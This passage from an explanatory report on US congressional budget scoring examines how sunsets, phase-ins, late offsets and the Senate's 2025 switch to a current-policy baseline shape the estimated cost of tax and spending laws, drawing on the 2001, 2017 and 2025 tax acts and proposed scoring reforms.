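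CBO estimated the law's interest costs at $789 billion with the extensions and $718 billion without them, according to its letter as quoted in The Center Square's *Republicans tout Trump tax cuts as CBO warns again of 'big, beautiful bill' cost*. So about $70 billion of the $858 billion is interest on the extra debt, and nearly $790 billion is the tax cuts themselves.

CBO's estimate leaves out temporary spending, such as money for defense and border enforcement. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *What's In the One Big Beautiful Bill Act?* (2025) includes that spending and estimates that making the temporary provisions permanent would add $1.3 trillion before interest through 2034. The same group's *Debt Could Reach 131% of GDP Under an Alternative Scenario* (2026) puts the figure at $1.9 trillion for fiscal 2026 to 2036. Much of the increase comes from the later period, which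 drops a year when the provisions were in force anyway and adds two years when they will have expired.

### Why 2028?

The deductions for tips, overtime and older people end almost six years before the window closes, so the Byrd rule cannot explain the date. Politics might explain it, because the last tax year covered is also the last full year of Trump's term, and the deductions will still be in force during the 2028 election. But the dates were already in the House bill, so they may also reflect the House's budget plan, which limited the House tax committee to between $4 trillion and $4.5 trillion of net tax cuts, depending on how much other committees saved.

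The business tax cuts in the same bill are better evidence that the limit mattered. The House bill let companies deduct the full price of new equipment immediately, through 2029. This cost only $37 billion over ten years, because a company that deducts everything in the first year has nothing left to deduct later, so tax receipts recover once the policy ends. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget lists the permanent version at $365 billion. The House also revived an immediate deduction for research costs through 2029, at a cost of $23 billion, compared with $142 billion if permanent.

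The Senate made both the equipment write-off and the research deduction permanent. By then, as the Tax Policy Center (2026) describes, Senate Republicans had adopted a baseline that treated extending the 2017 tax cuts as free, which left far more room under their limit. JCT scored the permanent equipment write-off at $363 billion and the research deduction at $141 billion. Senators also argued that companies need to know the rules before they invest, but this was just as true when the House chose the 2029 expiration date. The House most likely chose that date because its drafters wanted a permanent write-off but could not fit it under their limit.

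The Senate, however, kept the 2028 end date for the tip and overtime deductions and reduced their cost in other ways, so some senators may have been content to let them expire.

### What happened when the dates arrived

Congress has renewed most of the large tax cuts it scheduled to expire, though it let some smaller, more recent measures lapse. The table includes two pandemic measures for comparison.

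| Provision | First expiry date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 tax cuts | End of 2010 | Extended for two years, then mostly made permanent in January 2013 |
| 2003 cuts on dividends and capital gains | End of 2008 | Extended twice, then made permanent in 2013 with a higher rate for top incomes |
| 2003 child credit and marriage relief | End of 2004 | Extended in 2004, then made permanent in 2013 |
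| 2003 equipment write-off | End of 2004 | Lapsed, then returned in 2008 during a recession |
| 2017 cuts for individuals | End of 2025 | Nearly all made permanent in July 2025 |
| Larger child credit of 2021 | End of 2021 | Lapsed |
| Larger health insurance subsidies of 2021 | End of 2022 | Extended through 2025, then lapsed |
| 2025 deductions for tips, overtime and older people | End of 2028 | Not yet reached |

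In 2013 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calculated that Congress had made 82 percent of the Bush tax cuts permanent, measured by cost. Most of the rest had gone to people with high incomes. The top tax rate, for example, returned to 39.6 percent for single people with taxable income above $400,000 and couples above $450,000.

Counting the lines in JCT's estimate of the 2025 law gives a rough idea of the share for the 2017 act. The chapter on permanent tax relief for families has twenty lines. Sixteen extend 2017 provisions, many with additions. Two make the 2017 act's suspension of older deductions permanent. Another continues the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes at a higher level, and the last replaces a limit on itemized deductions that the 2017 act had suspended with a new one. Together the twenty lines cost $3.96 trillion over ten years, well over twice the score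 of the entire 2017 act.

This record shows that a current-law score was a poor forecast for the biggest tax cuts of the past 25 years. It does not prove that the sponsors intended each policy to last, and two well-remembered sunsets are a small sample. The outcome for the 2025 deductions is not yet known. The tip deduction was still temporary in late 2026, according to Nevada Political Journal's *No Tax on Tips Enters Second Year in Nevada*.

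### Do sunsets make Congress look again?

Some scholars think temporary laws are better than their reputation. Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that they let Congress act under uncertainty and correct its mistakes once it knows more. If a failed policy has a sunset, its opponents only have to block the renewal, rather than get a repeal through both chambers and past the president.

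George Yin, a law professor and former chief of staff of JCT, argues in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (2009) that a sunset hides less of a policy's cost than permanence does, provided that Congress takes each renewal's score seriously. A permanent law is scored only once, so its costs after the ten-year window never appear in any score. For example, a tax cut of $35 billion a year costs $700 billion over twenty years. If Congress passes it as a permanent law, the score includes only the first $350 billion. If Congress passes it as four consecutive five-year laws, each is scored at $175 billion, and the four scores add up to the full $700 billion.

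Rebecca Kysar, another law professor, disputes the proviso. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she argues that Congress often waives or avoids its budget rules when it renews a temporary provision, so the repeated scores do little to restrain it. By then, the low initial score has already made the policy easier to pass. She also thinks temporary laws make planning harder for people and take up time Congress could spend on other matters.

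Kysar's earlier article, *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), argues that expiring tax breaks encourage lobbying. A company with a permanent tax break has little reason to keep paying lobbyists to defend it. If the break expires every two years, the company has to keep asking for it, and legislators can use each renewal to raise campaign money. This argument applies best to provisions that benefit a small, well-organized group. The tip deduction might qualify, since Zaretsky's *New Tax Law, New Consequences* reports that the Tax Policy Center expected only about 3 percent of households to benefit from it in 2026. The argument applies less well to the 2017 income tax rates, which covered most taxpayers and were widely known to be expiring.

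The two largest renewals support Kysar's view on restraint. When Congress made most of the Bush tax cuts permanent in 2013, CBO estimated that the law would add nearly $4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The score was public, as Yin would want, but Congress did not offset the cost, and the law itself kept the whole amount off the PAYGO scorecards. In 2025, JCT published its $3.96 trillion estimate for the family tax provisions, but the Senate used a different estimate to enforce its rules.

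But the sunsets also changed what became law, because they gave later majorities a choice they would not otherwise have had. If the 2001 act had been permanent, Democrats would have needed a House majority to raise the top tax rate in 2013, and Republicans controlled the House. Because the old rates were about to return automatically, Republicans had to bargain, and the government kept 18 percent of the money. In 2025 Democrats could not get a Republican Congress to renew their own expiring health insurance subsidies, and the subsidies ended. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that reviving them permanently would cost $400 billion through 2036.

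### Experiments, emergencies and arbitrary dates

Yin's and Gersen's arguments are strongest when a sunset has a purpose of its own, as it does in an emergency, when the need is temporary. Congress cut workers' payroll tax by two percentage points in 2011 to help the economy recover, renewed the cut for 2012, and then let it end. A current-law score of the cut was a good guide to its cost.

When a policy is an experiment, its expiration date should leave enough time to collect evidence, and there should be some way to judge the result. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and set it to expire after 1985, partly to see whether companies would do more research. It then extended the credit more than a dozen times, let it lapse for a year in the mid-1990s, and made it permanent in 2015. Economists had plenty of evidence long before then, and rather than testing the credit, the later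 short renewals mainly kept each bill's score low.

A sunset date is arbitrary if it would change when the budget rules changed. The sunset of the 2001 tax cuts is the clearest case, since nothing about the policy required it to end in December 2010 and the law's heading gives the reason. The 2025 write-off for equipment is nearly as clear, because the date disappeared when the limit became easier to meet. The evidence is weaker for tips and overtime. A legislator could have chosen 2028 for the budget score, for the election, or because a four-year trial would be a reasonable way to learn whether employers relabel ordinary wages as tips.

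These categories also change over time. The larger health insurance subsidies began as pandemic relief, but after one extension they had lasted nearly five years, and many families had chosen plans they could not afford without them. A scorekeeper in 2021 could not have known that the subsidies would be extended past their first end date but expire on the second.

### Scoring temporary provisions as permanent

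One proposed fix is for scorekeepers to assume that temporary provisions will continue, as they already do for some spending. CBO explained in a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley about the 2025 bill that its baseline must follow rules in the 1985 deficit law. Under those rules, the baseline continues most older mandatory programs that spend more than $50 million a year, even if their legal authority is about to end. For programs created since 1997, scorekeepers decide case by case. The baseline also continues expiring excise taxes that pay for trust funds, such as the fuel taxes for highways, but it lets other temporary tax provisions expire. Congressional Budget Office (2025) gave the Senate one estimate of the bill using this baseline and another using the Senate's own.

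Food aid for poor families, for example, depends on a farm bill that Congress renews every few years. The baseline assumes that the aid will continue, so renewing it unchanged is scored as costing nothing. A law that raises benefits is charged for the increase in every year of the budget window, so its drafters gain nothing from an early expiry date.

The same approach, applied to taxes, would have raised the score of the tip deduction from about $32 billion to at least $74 billion. In the $350 billion example, the five-year tax cut would score at $700 billion and break the cap. The effect would be even larger under the Byrd rule, because scorekeepers would have to show a loss in year eleven whatever the expiry date. The 2001 tax cuts would therefore have needed either permanent offsets or 60 votes.

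Scoring temporary policies as permanent would also overstate the cost of policies that really are temporary. A single tax rebate of $100 billion during a recession would score at $1 trillion. Congress would need an exemption for emergencies and experiments, and someone would have to decide what qualifies. If drafters could claim the exemption by adding a sentence to the bill, the rule would probably fail as the 1987 ban on timing shifts did. If CBO decided, its staff would have to judge whether legislators meant what they wrote, which CBO has good reasons to avoid.

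Savings would also need careful treatment, because if a temporary tax increase were scored as permanent, perhaps three years of revenue would appear to pay for ten years of spending. A cautious rule would assume that tax cuts continue and tax increases expire. It would overstate deficits on average, but drafters would gain less from their choice of expiration date.

Renewals are also a problem, because once the baseline includes a policy, extending it is scored as costing nothing. This is fair if the original law paid for the whole period, but the sponsors of most existing tax breaks paid for only a few years. Congress would have to apply the new convention only to new provisions, or supporters of the existing tax breaks would avoid the cost of later years both at enactment and at renewal.

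Even the spending rule can be gamed. The Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children whose families earn slightly too much for Medicaid. For fiscal 2015, then the last year of its funding, Congress gave it two half-year payments of $2.85 billion each and a one-time payment of about $15.4 billion. The baseline carried forward only the half-year payments, so it assumed that a program with about $21 billion of funding would continue at $5.7 billion a year. The drafters presumably split the money this way to keep down the assumed future cost and therefore the score.

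A milder fix is to keep the official score but require a second estimate that assumes the policies are permanent. CBO and JCT already produce these estimates when members of Congress ask. A second estimate cannot block a bill, so it matters only if legislators care about it. Manchin apparently did in 2021. In 2025, before the Senate voted, JCT's figures showed that making the House bill's temporary tax provisions permanent would add nearly $1.5 trillion to its cost. The Senate passed its version by a single vote, with the tax breaks for tips, overtime and older people still set to expire.

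## Phase-ins and costs that arrive after the window

A sunset removes the last years of a policy from the score. Congress can get a similar reduction in the early years by phasing a policy in slowly or starting it late, and can then leave it in place permanently.

Suppose a new benefit costs $10 billion a year once everyone who qualifies receives it. If it starts in full, it scores at $100 billion over ten years. If Congress phases it in evenly over the decade, it costs $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second, and so on up to $10 billion in the tenth. The ten-year score falls to $55 billion, but from year ten on the benefit still costs the full $10 billion a year. If it instead starts in full in year six, it scores at $50 billion.

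Drafters can also choose when the offsets take effect. A bill can offset early spending with savings that come years later, or permanent spending with temporary savings.

| Effect on the deficit, $ billion | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Ten-year score | Year 10 alone | Years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit starts in full | +50 | +50 | +100 | +10 | +100 |
| Benefit phases in evenly over ten years | +15 | +40 | +55 | +10 | +100 |
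| Benefit starts in year 6 | 0 | +50 | +50 | +10 | +100 |
| Spending of 10 a year in years 1 and 2, savings of 10 a year in years 9 and 10 | +20 | −20 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Permanent benefit, savings of 20 a year in years 1–5 only | −50 | +50 | 0 | +10 | +100 |

Delays often have practical reasons. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 began its main insurance subsidies in 2014, and officials needed some of that time to build the marketplaces where people would use them. The window also undercounts savings that build slowly. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The Better Budget Process Initiative* (2015) gives the example of tying the retirement age to life expectancy, which would save little or nothing in the first ten years but a great deal later.

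### Repealing the estate tax

The 2001 tax cuts combined a sunset with several phase-ins. The child tax credit rose from $500 to $600 in the first year but was not due to reach $1,000 until 2010, the last year before the law expired. The cut to the estate tax, which falls on wealth left at death, was weighted even more toward the end. The top rate would drop in steps from 55 percent to 45 percent, and the exempt amount would rise from $675,000 to $3.5 million. The tax would then be repealed only for people who died in 2010, and it would return in 2011.

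The Joint Committee on Taxation (2001) put the cost of the estate and gift tax changes at $138.0 billion through fiscal 2011, with $53.9 billion, or 39 percent, in the final year. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 8* explains that most of the revenue loss from the 2010 repeal would show up in fiscal 2011 because heirs have nine months after a death to file a return. For someone who died in January 2010, the deadline would have been in October, the first month of fiscal 2011. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the PAYGO law of the time covered only the current year, the budget year and the next four, a period that ended with fiscal 2006. By then the changes would have cost $24.9 billion, less than a fifth of the total through 2011.

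*Lower-Cost Estate Tax Repeal Reflects Slow Phase-In* (Friedman 2001) links the delay to a budget limit. It discusses an earlier House bill that put off repeal until 2011. JCT estimated that the bill would cost $186 billion over ten years, while immediate repeal would cost $662 billion. The House had set a target of $1.6 trillion for all tax cuts and had already passed more than $1.3 trillion of them. That left about $310 billion for the remaining parts of President Bush's plan, which the administration priced at $530 billion.

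The phase-in was also a poor fit for the policy's stated purpose. Supporters of repeal complained that the estate tax made planning complicated, but a lawyer told the House tax committee that a slow repeal would complicate it further, because people would need alternative wills depending on whether they died before or after the repeal took full effect.

Friedman estimated that the House bill would cost about $1.3 trillion in its second decade, nearly seven times as much as in its first. The estimate includes large income tax losses, because without a gift tax wealthy families could shift assets to relatives in lower tax brackets. He acknowledged that very effective rules against avoidance might reduce the figure to $800 billion.

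Neither figure materialized. The final law kept the gift tax, and full repeal of the estate tax lasted only a year. The House voted in 2005 to make repeal permanent, but the Senate did not. By June 2006, JCT estimated that permanent repeal would cost $387 billion over ten years, according to a history hosted by NAEPC, an association of estate planners. In December 2010, Congress brought the estate tax back with a $5 million exemption.

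### Spending now and saving later

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 raised the limits on annual appropriations for two years and offset the cost over ten. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, $47 billion of the act's $85 billion in offsets came in the last two years of the window, compared with $17 billion if the savings had been spread evenly. Much of the late savings came from extending automatic cuts in Medicare and other mandatory programs. Those cuts were already due to run through 2021, so extending them could save money only after that.

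When savings are scheduled for later years, opponents have time to undo them. One of the 2013 offsets reduced cost-of-living increases for younger military retirees. Congress repealed most of that reduction within two months, before it took effect, and replaced the savings by extending the automatic cuts for another year. The Committee notes that many policymakers have since proposed repealing those cuts too.

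The Affordable Care Act also relied on a late offset. Its tax on expensive employer health plans, often called the Cadillac tax, was due to start in 2018, the ninth year of the window. The delay gave employers and unions time to renegotiate their plans and to lobby. Congress postponed the tax to 2020, then to 2022, and repealed it in December 2019, before anyone had paid it.

Even when the savings arrive on schedule, the government has to borrow in the meantime. The Committee calculates that spending $100 billion in 2018 and saving $100 billion in 2027 would add $28 billion in interest. The official score would be zero, because cost estimates by long-standing convention do not typically include interest on the extra debt, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Committee proposes counting this interest on PAYGO scorecards, which would make late offsets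 more expensive without banning them.

### Temporary savings for permanent costs

The Affordable Care Act also created CLASS, a voluntary federal insurance program for long-term care. Members would have paid premiums for five years before they could claim benefits, so the program would have taken in money long before it paid much out. It was scored as saving $70 billion over ten years. A private insurer would have recorded expected claims alongside the premiums, but federal scoring counted cash in the year it was due to come in, so the sponsors could use the projected savings to help pay for the rest of the law.

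The same law required CLASS to be financially sound for 75 years. In October 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, told Congress she could not see a workable way to run it on those terms. Congress repealed the program in January 2013, before anyone had enrolled. By then CBO no longer expected the program to collect any premiums, so it scored the repeal as costing nothing, and Congress did not have to replace the $70 billion.

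A House bill of 2014 would have permanently replaced the formula for paying doctors under Medicare, at a cost of $138 billion over ten years. To pay for this, it would have delayed the requirement to have health insurance by five years, which would have saved $159 billion because fewer people would have taken up subsidized coverage. The bill would therefore have more than paid for itself over ten years, but it would have added heavily to deficits in the second five years.

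In 2015 Congress replaced the formula with a law that offset only part of its cost. The old formula called for steep cuts in doctors' fees, which Congress had repeatedly put off, usually with offsets. The new law scored at a net cost of about $140 billion over the first decade. The Committee put the net cost over two decades at more than $500 billion, because the savings would grow more slowly than the payments to doctors. That implies a cost of at least $360 billion in the second decade.

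This law is harder to describe as designed around the ten-year window. Its score showed a large cost, and the Senate passed it anyway, by 92 votes to 8. The score also measured that cost against a baseline of fee cuts that hardly anyone expected to happen. But the first-decade figure was still a poor guide to the second decade.

### The Senate's rule on later decades

The Senate's main defense against such costs is a point of order covering the four decades after the window. The Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order* says the rule bars any bill that would, on balance, add more than $5 billion to the on-budget deficit in any of those decades. "On-budget" excludes the Social Security trust funds and the Postal Service. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The clinics bill with a late start and no expiry date would add $2 billion a year after the window, or $20 billion a decade, so it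 would break the rule.

An earlier version of the rule limited increases in spending, and the budget resolution for fiscal 2009 changed the test to deficits. The current wording, from 2015, is in section 3101 of Congress' *S. Con. Res. 11*. It requires CBO to estimate "to the extent practicable" whether a bill would exceed the limit, but not by how much. According to LegiScan's *US SCR11*, the rule exempted certain bills to repeal the Affordable Care Act.

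The House counterpart covered only mandatory spending, so a tax cut of any size complied with it. A later version reduced the limit from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Lynch reports that the House rule was no longer in effect by June 2019.

In the eight years to January 2015, the Senate waived its rule three times and sustained an objection under it once. The rule may have discouraged other bills, but a sponsor can comply by adding a sunset. It would not have stopped the one-year repeal of the estate tax, for example, because the repeal cost almost nothing in later decades. The rule also comes from a budget resolution, so a simple majority could remove it through another resolution. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget wants Congress to write the rule into law and apply it to the House.

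### Testing the later years of the window

In 1994 the Senate added another check by revising its PAYGO rule so that a bill had to break even over years six to ten taken alone, as well as over the first five. *The New Adventures of “Old” Pay-Go* (2008), a bulletin from the Senate Budget Committee's Republican minority, says some members had been scheduling spending after year five to avoid the rule. In 2007, when Democrats held the majority, the Senate replaced the separate test with running totals from the start of the window.

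The bulletin argues that this made gaming easier. In its example, Congress spends $9 billion in 2009 and pays for it by extending customs fees in 2015 to 2017. The bill breaks even over ten years but not over the first five, so Congress also moves $9 billion of corporate tax from 2013 to 2012.

| Effect on the deficit, $ billion | 2008–2012 | 2013–2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spending | +9 | 0 | +9 |
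| Customs fees | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Corporate tax shift | −9 | +9 | 0 |
| Net effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is deficit-neutral on paper, though the bulletin puts the interest at $4 billion. But the example does not prove the bulletin's point about the 1994 test, because the bill also breaks even in years six to ten and so would have passed that test too. The test was better suited to catching bills that combined permanent costs with temporary savings, such as the 2014 House bill, which would have failed it.

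The Senate's current PAYGO rule has no separate test for years six to ten. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget has proposed restoring that test and notes that CBO already publishes the necessary figures. The Committee also suggests a stricter final-year test, which Congress has not adopted, under which a bill could not increase the deficit in year ten. A slow phase-in would gain nothing under this stricter test, since the offsets would have to match the full annual cost by the end of the window. The delayed clinics bill would fail it by $2 billion.

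A final-year test would have its own weaknesses. Any policy that expired in year nine would pass, and CLASS would have passed too, because CBO expected it to take in more than it paid out for well over a decade. The test would also favor late offsets like those of 2013. And because it covers a single year, drafters could try to meet it by moving a payment out of that year, as they did under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings.

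Budget offices might help by changing how they present their figures, without a new rule. *How Budget Offices Should Reframe Our Long-Term Budget Problems*, by Steuerle and Quakenbush, proposes that they show how much annual spending and revenue will differ from today's levels in one, ten and 25 years. A benefit that took a decade to phase in would appear at its full annual cost in the ten-year figures.

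### Present value for federal loans

Congress did adopt a longer horizon for one part of the budget. Since 1990, scorekeepers have recorded the expected lifetime cost of most federal loans and loan guarantees, in present value, when the government commits to them.

Under cash accounting, a loan guarantee looks free until borrowers default. Suppose the government guarantees $1 billion of loans and expects to pay $50 million for defaults in twelve years. A ten-year cash score would be zero. Present-value accounting would make the sponsors count the loss immediately, at about $31 million if the interest rate is 4 percent. It also corrects the way cash accounting overstates the cost of a new government loan, which it treats much like a grant even if nearly all of the money will be repaid.

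The choice of interest rate is still in dispute. The 2015 budget resolution lets the chairman of either budget committee request "fair-value" estimates, which price a loan roughly as a private investor would and usually make federal lending look more expensive.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget would extend this kind of accounting to other long-term commitments, such as pensions and health benefits for retired federal employees. The method would have suited CLASS, where premiums came with a promise of later benefits. It is harder to apply to a tax cut, because agencies can estimate a loan's cost from its repayment schedule and records of past defaults but have nothing comparable for estimating what a tax cut will cost in year thirty.

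### How precise does a distant estimate need to be?

Long-range forecasts can be badly wrong, so blocking a bill because of one might seem unfair. CBO calls its thirty-year projections "very uncertain", as Lynch notes, because they depend on productivity, interest rates, health costs and how many people work. But in 2019 it still concluded that, if laws did not change, federal debt would probably be much larger relative to the economy by 2049.

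The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget similarly accepts that a precise dollar figure may be impossible and suggests a range or a share of GDP instead. CBO has done this for a few major bills at members' request, including the Affordable Care Act and the Senate's immigration bill. It sorted each bill's provisions into broad groups and projected how fast each group would grow. It expected the Affordable Care Act to reduce deficits in the second decade by an amount in a broad range around half a percent of GDP. Congress later removed part of those savings by repealing the Cadillac tax, but the same could happen to savings in a ten-year estimate.

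Sometimes even the direction of a bill's long-run effect on deficits is uncertain. Suppose a bill's costs begin at $10 billion a year and its savings at $12 billion, with the savings growing by 3 percent a year. If the costs grow by 6 percent a year, they overtake the savings in about six years, and the bill adds to deficits throughout the second decade. If they grow by 4 percent, they take almost nineteen years to overtake the savings, and the bill reduces deficits over the second decade as a whole. A forecaster could easily be wrong about the growth of health costs by two percentage points. A rule that relies on direction works better for a case like the 2015 physician-payment law, where the costs already exceeded the savings and were growing faster.

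The Committee would require second-decade estimates only for large bills, such as those that change spending or revenue by more than 0.25 percent of GDP. It would count high costs forecast for year fifteen against a bill, but would not let savings forecast for that year pay for spending today. Otherwise the sponsors of a disease-prevention program could justify spending now by citing savings that no one could check for more than a decade. A proposal by Representatives Reid Ribble and Mark Pocan would have given CBO a long-term scoring division with $5 million a year, but Congress did not enact it.

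## Changing the baseline, the window or the scorecard

The drafters of the bills described so far fitted their policies to the existing scoring rules. A majority in Congress can also leave a policy alone and change how scorekeepers measure it, by picking a different baseline, lengthening the budget window, or taking a law's cost off the PAYGO scorecards. AI developers can similarly revise the safety frameworks they write for themselves.

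The fixes for timing shifts, sunsets and phase-ins offer little protection against changes to the baseline. The 2010 ban on timing shifts compares payment dates, and a final-year test would compare costs with offsets in year ten. Both require a baseline, but neither settles who chooses it. If the chairman of a budget committee declares that an expiring tax cut is part of the baseline, extending it adds no cost to the score in year ten or any later year.

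### How $3.8 trillion left the score

Most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025, so CBO's baseline showed revenue rising after that. Against that baseline, a permanent extension would cost trillions of dollars and increase deficits after the window, which the Byrd rule forbids. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 votes needed to waive the rule.

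Both chambers adopted a budget resolution in April 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *H.Con.Res. 14* (2025), the resolution let the House tax committee add up to $4.5 trillion to deficits over ten years but gave the Senate Finance Committee only $1.5 trillion, although both planned to extend the same tax cuts. The Senate committee could work within the smaller figure because section 3004 let the Senate Budget Committee's chairman, Lindsey Graham, use a current-policy baseline for taxes.

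In June, after JCT estimated the effect of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 act, Graham used a Senate baseline that treated those provisions as continuing. He cited section 312 of the Budget Act, under which the budget committees supply the estimates, as his authority to enforce the rules this way.

CBO scored the Senate bill against both baselines. The first column below comes mainly from the June 28 score by the Congressional Budget Office (2025), and the totals in the second column come from Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). The figures for the Finance Committee's part come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025).

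| Effect over fiscal 2025–2034, $ trillion | Senate's adjusted baseline | CBO's current-law baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −0.8 | −4.5 |
| Spending | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Deficit | −0.5 | +3.3 |
| Deficit, Finance Committee's part alone | −0.3 | +3.5 |
| Does the Finance part raise deficits after 2034? | No | Yes |

The two scores of the same text differ by about $3.8 trillion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* explains that the saving meant the bill would add about $0.5 trillion less to deficits than extending all of the expiring 2017 tax cuts would. It did not mean that the government would borrow less than CBO had projected in January. The $3.9 trillion in the title is the Committee's own figure under current law and includes nearly $700 billion of interest.

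The final law was similar. In July the Congressional Budget Office estimated that, measured against a current-law baseline, it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits through 2034, and more in later years.

Under the adjusted baseline, the temporary 2017 tax provisions were assumed to continue past 2025, but scorekeepers still counted the new deductions for tips, overtime and older people as ending in 2028. The sponsors could therefore ignore the old expiry dates and use the new ones to lower the bill's estimated cost in the same score. *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit*, a partisan document from House Budget Committee Democrats, accurately criticizes these "internally inconsistent assumptions about expiring policies".

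### What the parliamentarian decided

The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, is a nonpartisan official who advises the presiding officer on the rules. Democrats wanted her to rule against the new baseline before the Senate debated the budget resolution in April, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee later wrote, in a list of their Byrd rule objections to the bill, that she had still not resolved the question.

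On June 28 they asked for a joint meeting with the parliamentarian, and Graham declined. The Washington Examiner's *Senate spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry ‘hypocrisy’* (2025) reports that his spokeswoman said the decision belonged to the Budget chairman and the matter was settled. Two days later Graham told the Senate that nobody was overruling the parliamentarian, because she had said it was up to him to set the baseline. If his account is right, she decided who could choose the baseline. His account doesn't suggest that she endorsed current policy as the right measure or found that the tax cuts complied with the Byrd rule.

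The Republican senators who were presiding made the formal rulings. On June 29 the majority leader, John Thune, objected that his own side's bill would increase deficits after the window, and explained that he wanted the presiding officer to reject the objection. According to the Congressional Record (2025), the presiding officer rejected it, saying that section 312 required him to rely on the Budget Committee.

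The next day Thune raised a second objection, that the Finance Committee had not complied with its instructions, and the presiding officer again rejected it. Democrats appealed both rulings, and the Congressional Record (2025) for June 30 shows that the Senate upheld each by 53 votes to 47.

Under the Byrd rule, both a waiver and a successful appeal take 60 votes, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so it mattered which side had to appeal. If the presiding officer had used CBO's current-law figures and upheld Thune's objections, Republicans would have needed 60 votes to waive the rule or overturn the ruling. Because he rejected the objections, Democrats needed 60 votes to overturn his decision.

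Democrats also asked the presiding officer four questions, and his answers helped their argument. He confirmed that the Senate had until then always used a current-law baseline to enforce budget rules on reconciliation bills. The House bill had used that baseline, and so did nine of the Senate bill's ten titles. The Finance title used current policy for taxes and current law for health programs such as Medicaid.

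The second ruling left Graham with a great deal of power. The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies* reports that the presiding officer would sustain a budgetary objection only if Graham said that the bill broke the rules. The parliamentarian kept her usual role in Byrd rule questions that do not depend on the size of a deficit. VerBruggen's *A Better Byrd Rule* reports that she rejected a provision overriding state laws on AI but allowed a version that attached the condition to federal funds.

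### Eight years scored out of eighteen

Changing baselines between a law and its extension can remove most of a policy's cost from the official scores. Suppose Congress cuts a tax by $100 billion a year and sets the cut to expire after eight years. Under a current-law baseline, the cut scores at $800 billion. Congress then extends it for ten more years, and scorekeepers switch to a current-policy baseline, which already includes the tax cut, so the extension scores at zero. The two scores add up to $800 billion, but the government gives up $1,800 billion in revenue over the 18 years.

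| Baseline used, $ billion | Score of the original law | Score of the extension | Total recorded | Actual cost over 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law both times | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Current policy both times | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Current law, then current policy | 800 | 0 | 800 | 1,800 |

In the second row, scorekeepers assume from the start that the cut will continue, so they charge the original law for all ten years of its window. They still miss years eleven to eighteen, as they would with any permanent law. The third row has the largest gap because scorekeepers charge neither law for anything after year eight.

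The 2017 tax cuts for individuals are an example of the third row. The original score covered eight years of them, and in 2025 the Senate enforced its rules as if the cuts had no end date. If a future Budget chairman puts the tip deduction in the baseline in the same way, renewing it will appear to cost nothing.

### The argument for current policy

Supporters of the change had a reasonable point about forecasting, because by 2025 few people expected Congress to let taxes rise on most households the following January. Thune told the Senate that the bill only extended existing tax policy and would prevent a tax increase of more than $4 trillion. Finance Committee chairman Mike Crapo objected to a method that counts declining to raise taxes as adding to the deficit. Current-law scoring does look odd to a taxpayer whose rate stays the same.

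The spending baseline also gives their case some support, because it already assumes that most large programs will continue. But when Congress creates such a program, the score includes its cost for the full ten years. Supporters of the 2025 bill wanted the baseline to assume that the 2017 tax cuts would continue too, even though the 2017 act's score had left out the cost of continuing them through the last two years of its ten-year window.

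Graham also cited precedents. In 2008 the Democratic Budget chairman, Kent Conrad, changed the baseline for a farm bill, and his Republican predecessor, Judd Gregg, agreed that he had the right to. In 2012, Graham said, both parties used current policy to extend the Bush tax cuts. In 2022 Bernie Sanders, then the chairman, told CBO to change its scoring to accommodate money for Head Start, a preschool program. Republican staff also circulated a 2022 report in which Sanders said the committee "makes the call on questions of numbers".

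Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that no chairman had ever used this power in reconciliation, which the presiding officer had confirmed. He added that the official estimate of the 2012 bill used current law. The figures support him, because the estimate showed a ten-year cost of nearly $4 trillion, and extending existing tax cuts would have cost little or nothing when measured against current policy.

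The precedents do show that chairmen have had discretion over estimates for years. But in 2025 a generous baseline let 53 senators pass a bill alone through reconciliation. A generous baseline does not have that effect outside reconciliation, because opponents can still filibuster the bill.

The Statutory PAYGO Act of 2010 is arguably a closer precedent. It made exceptions for laws that continued certain existing policies, including middle-class tax cuts and Medicare fees for doctors. When Congress extended the Bush tax cuts in December 2010, these exceptions kept $408 billion off the ten-year scorecard. However, the act named the policies, and the exceptions applied only to laws enacted by the end of 2011. In 2025 the choice belonged to a single committee chairman, under authority a simple majority had given him.

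In directed scoring, lawmakers tell scorekeepers which assumptions to use. CBO can then do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a misleading number. Crapo correctly said that CBO had scored the bill as reducing deficits by more than $500 billion. CBO also published the current-law score, and Merkley put CBO's letter about it into the official record, but this did not change the ruling.

*Techniques for Preventing a Budget Sequester* (Keith, 2002) describes a backlash against the methods lawmakers had used to stay within their limits for fiscal 2000, such as classing $23.7 billion of appropriations as emergency spending. Later budget resolutions created a point of order against directed scoring in general appropriations acts, but it applied only in the House.

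### A longer window

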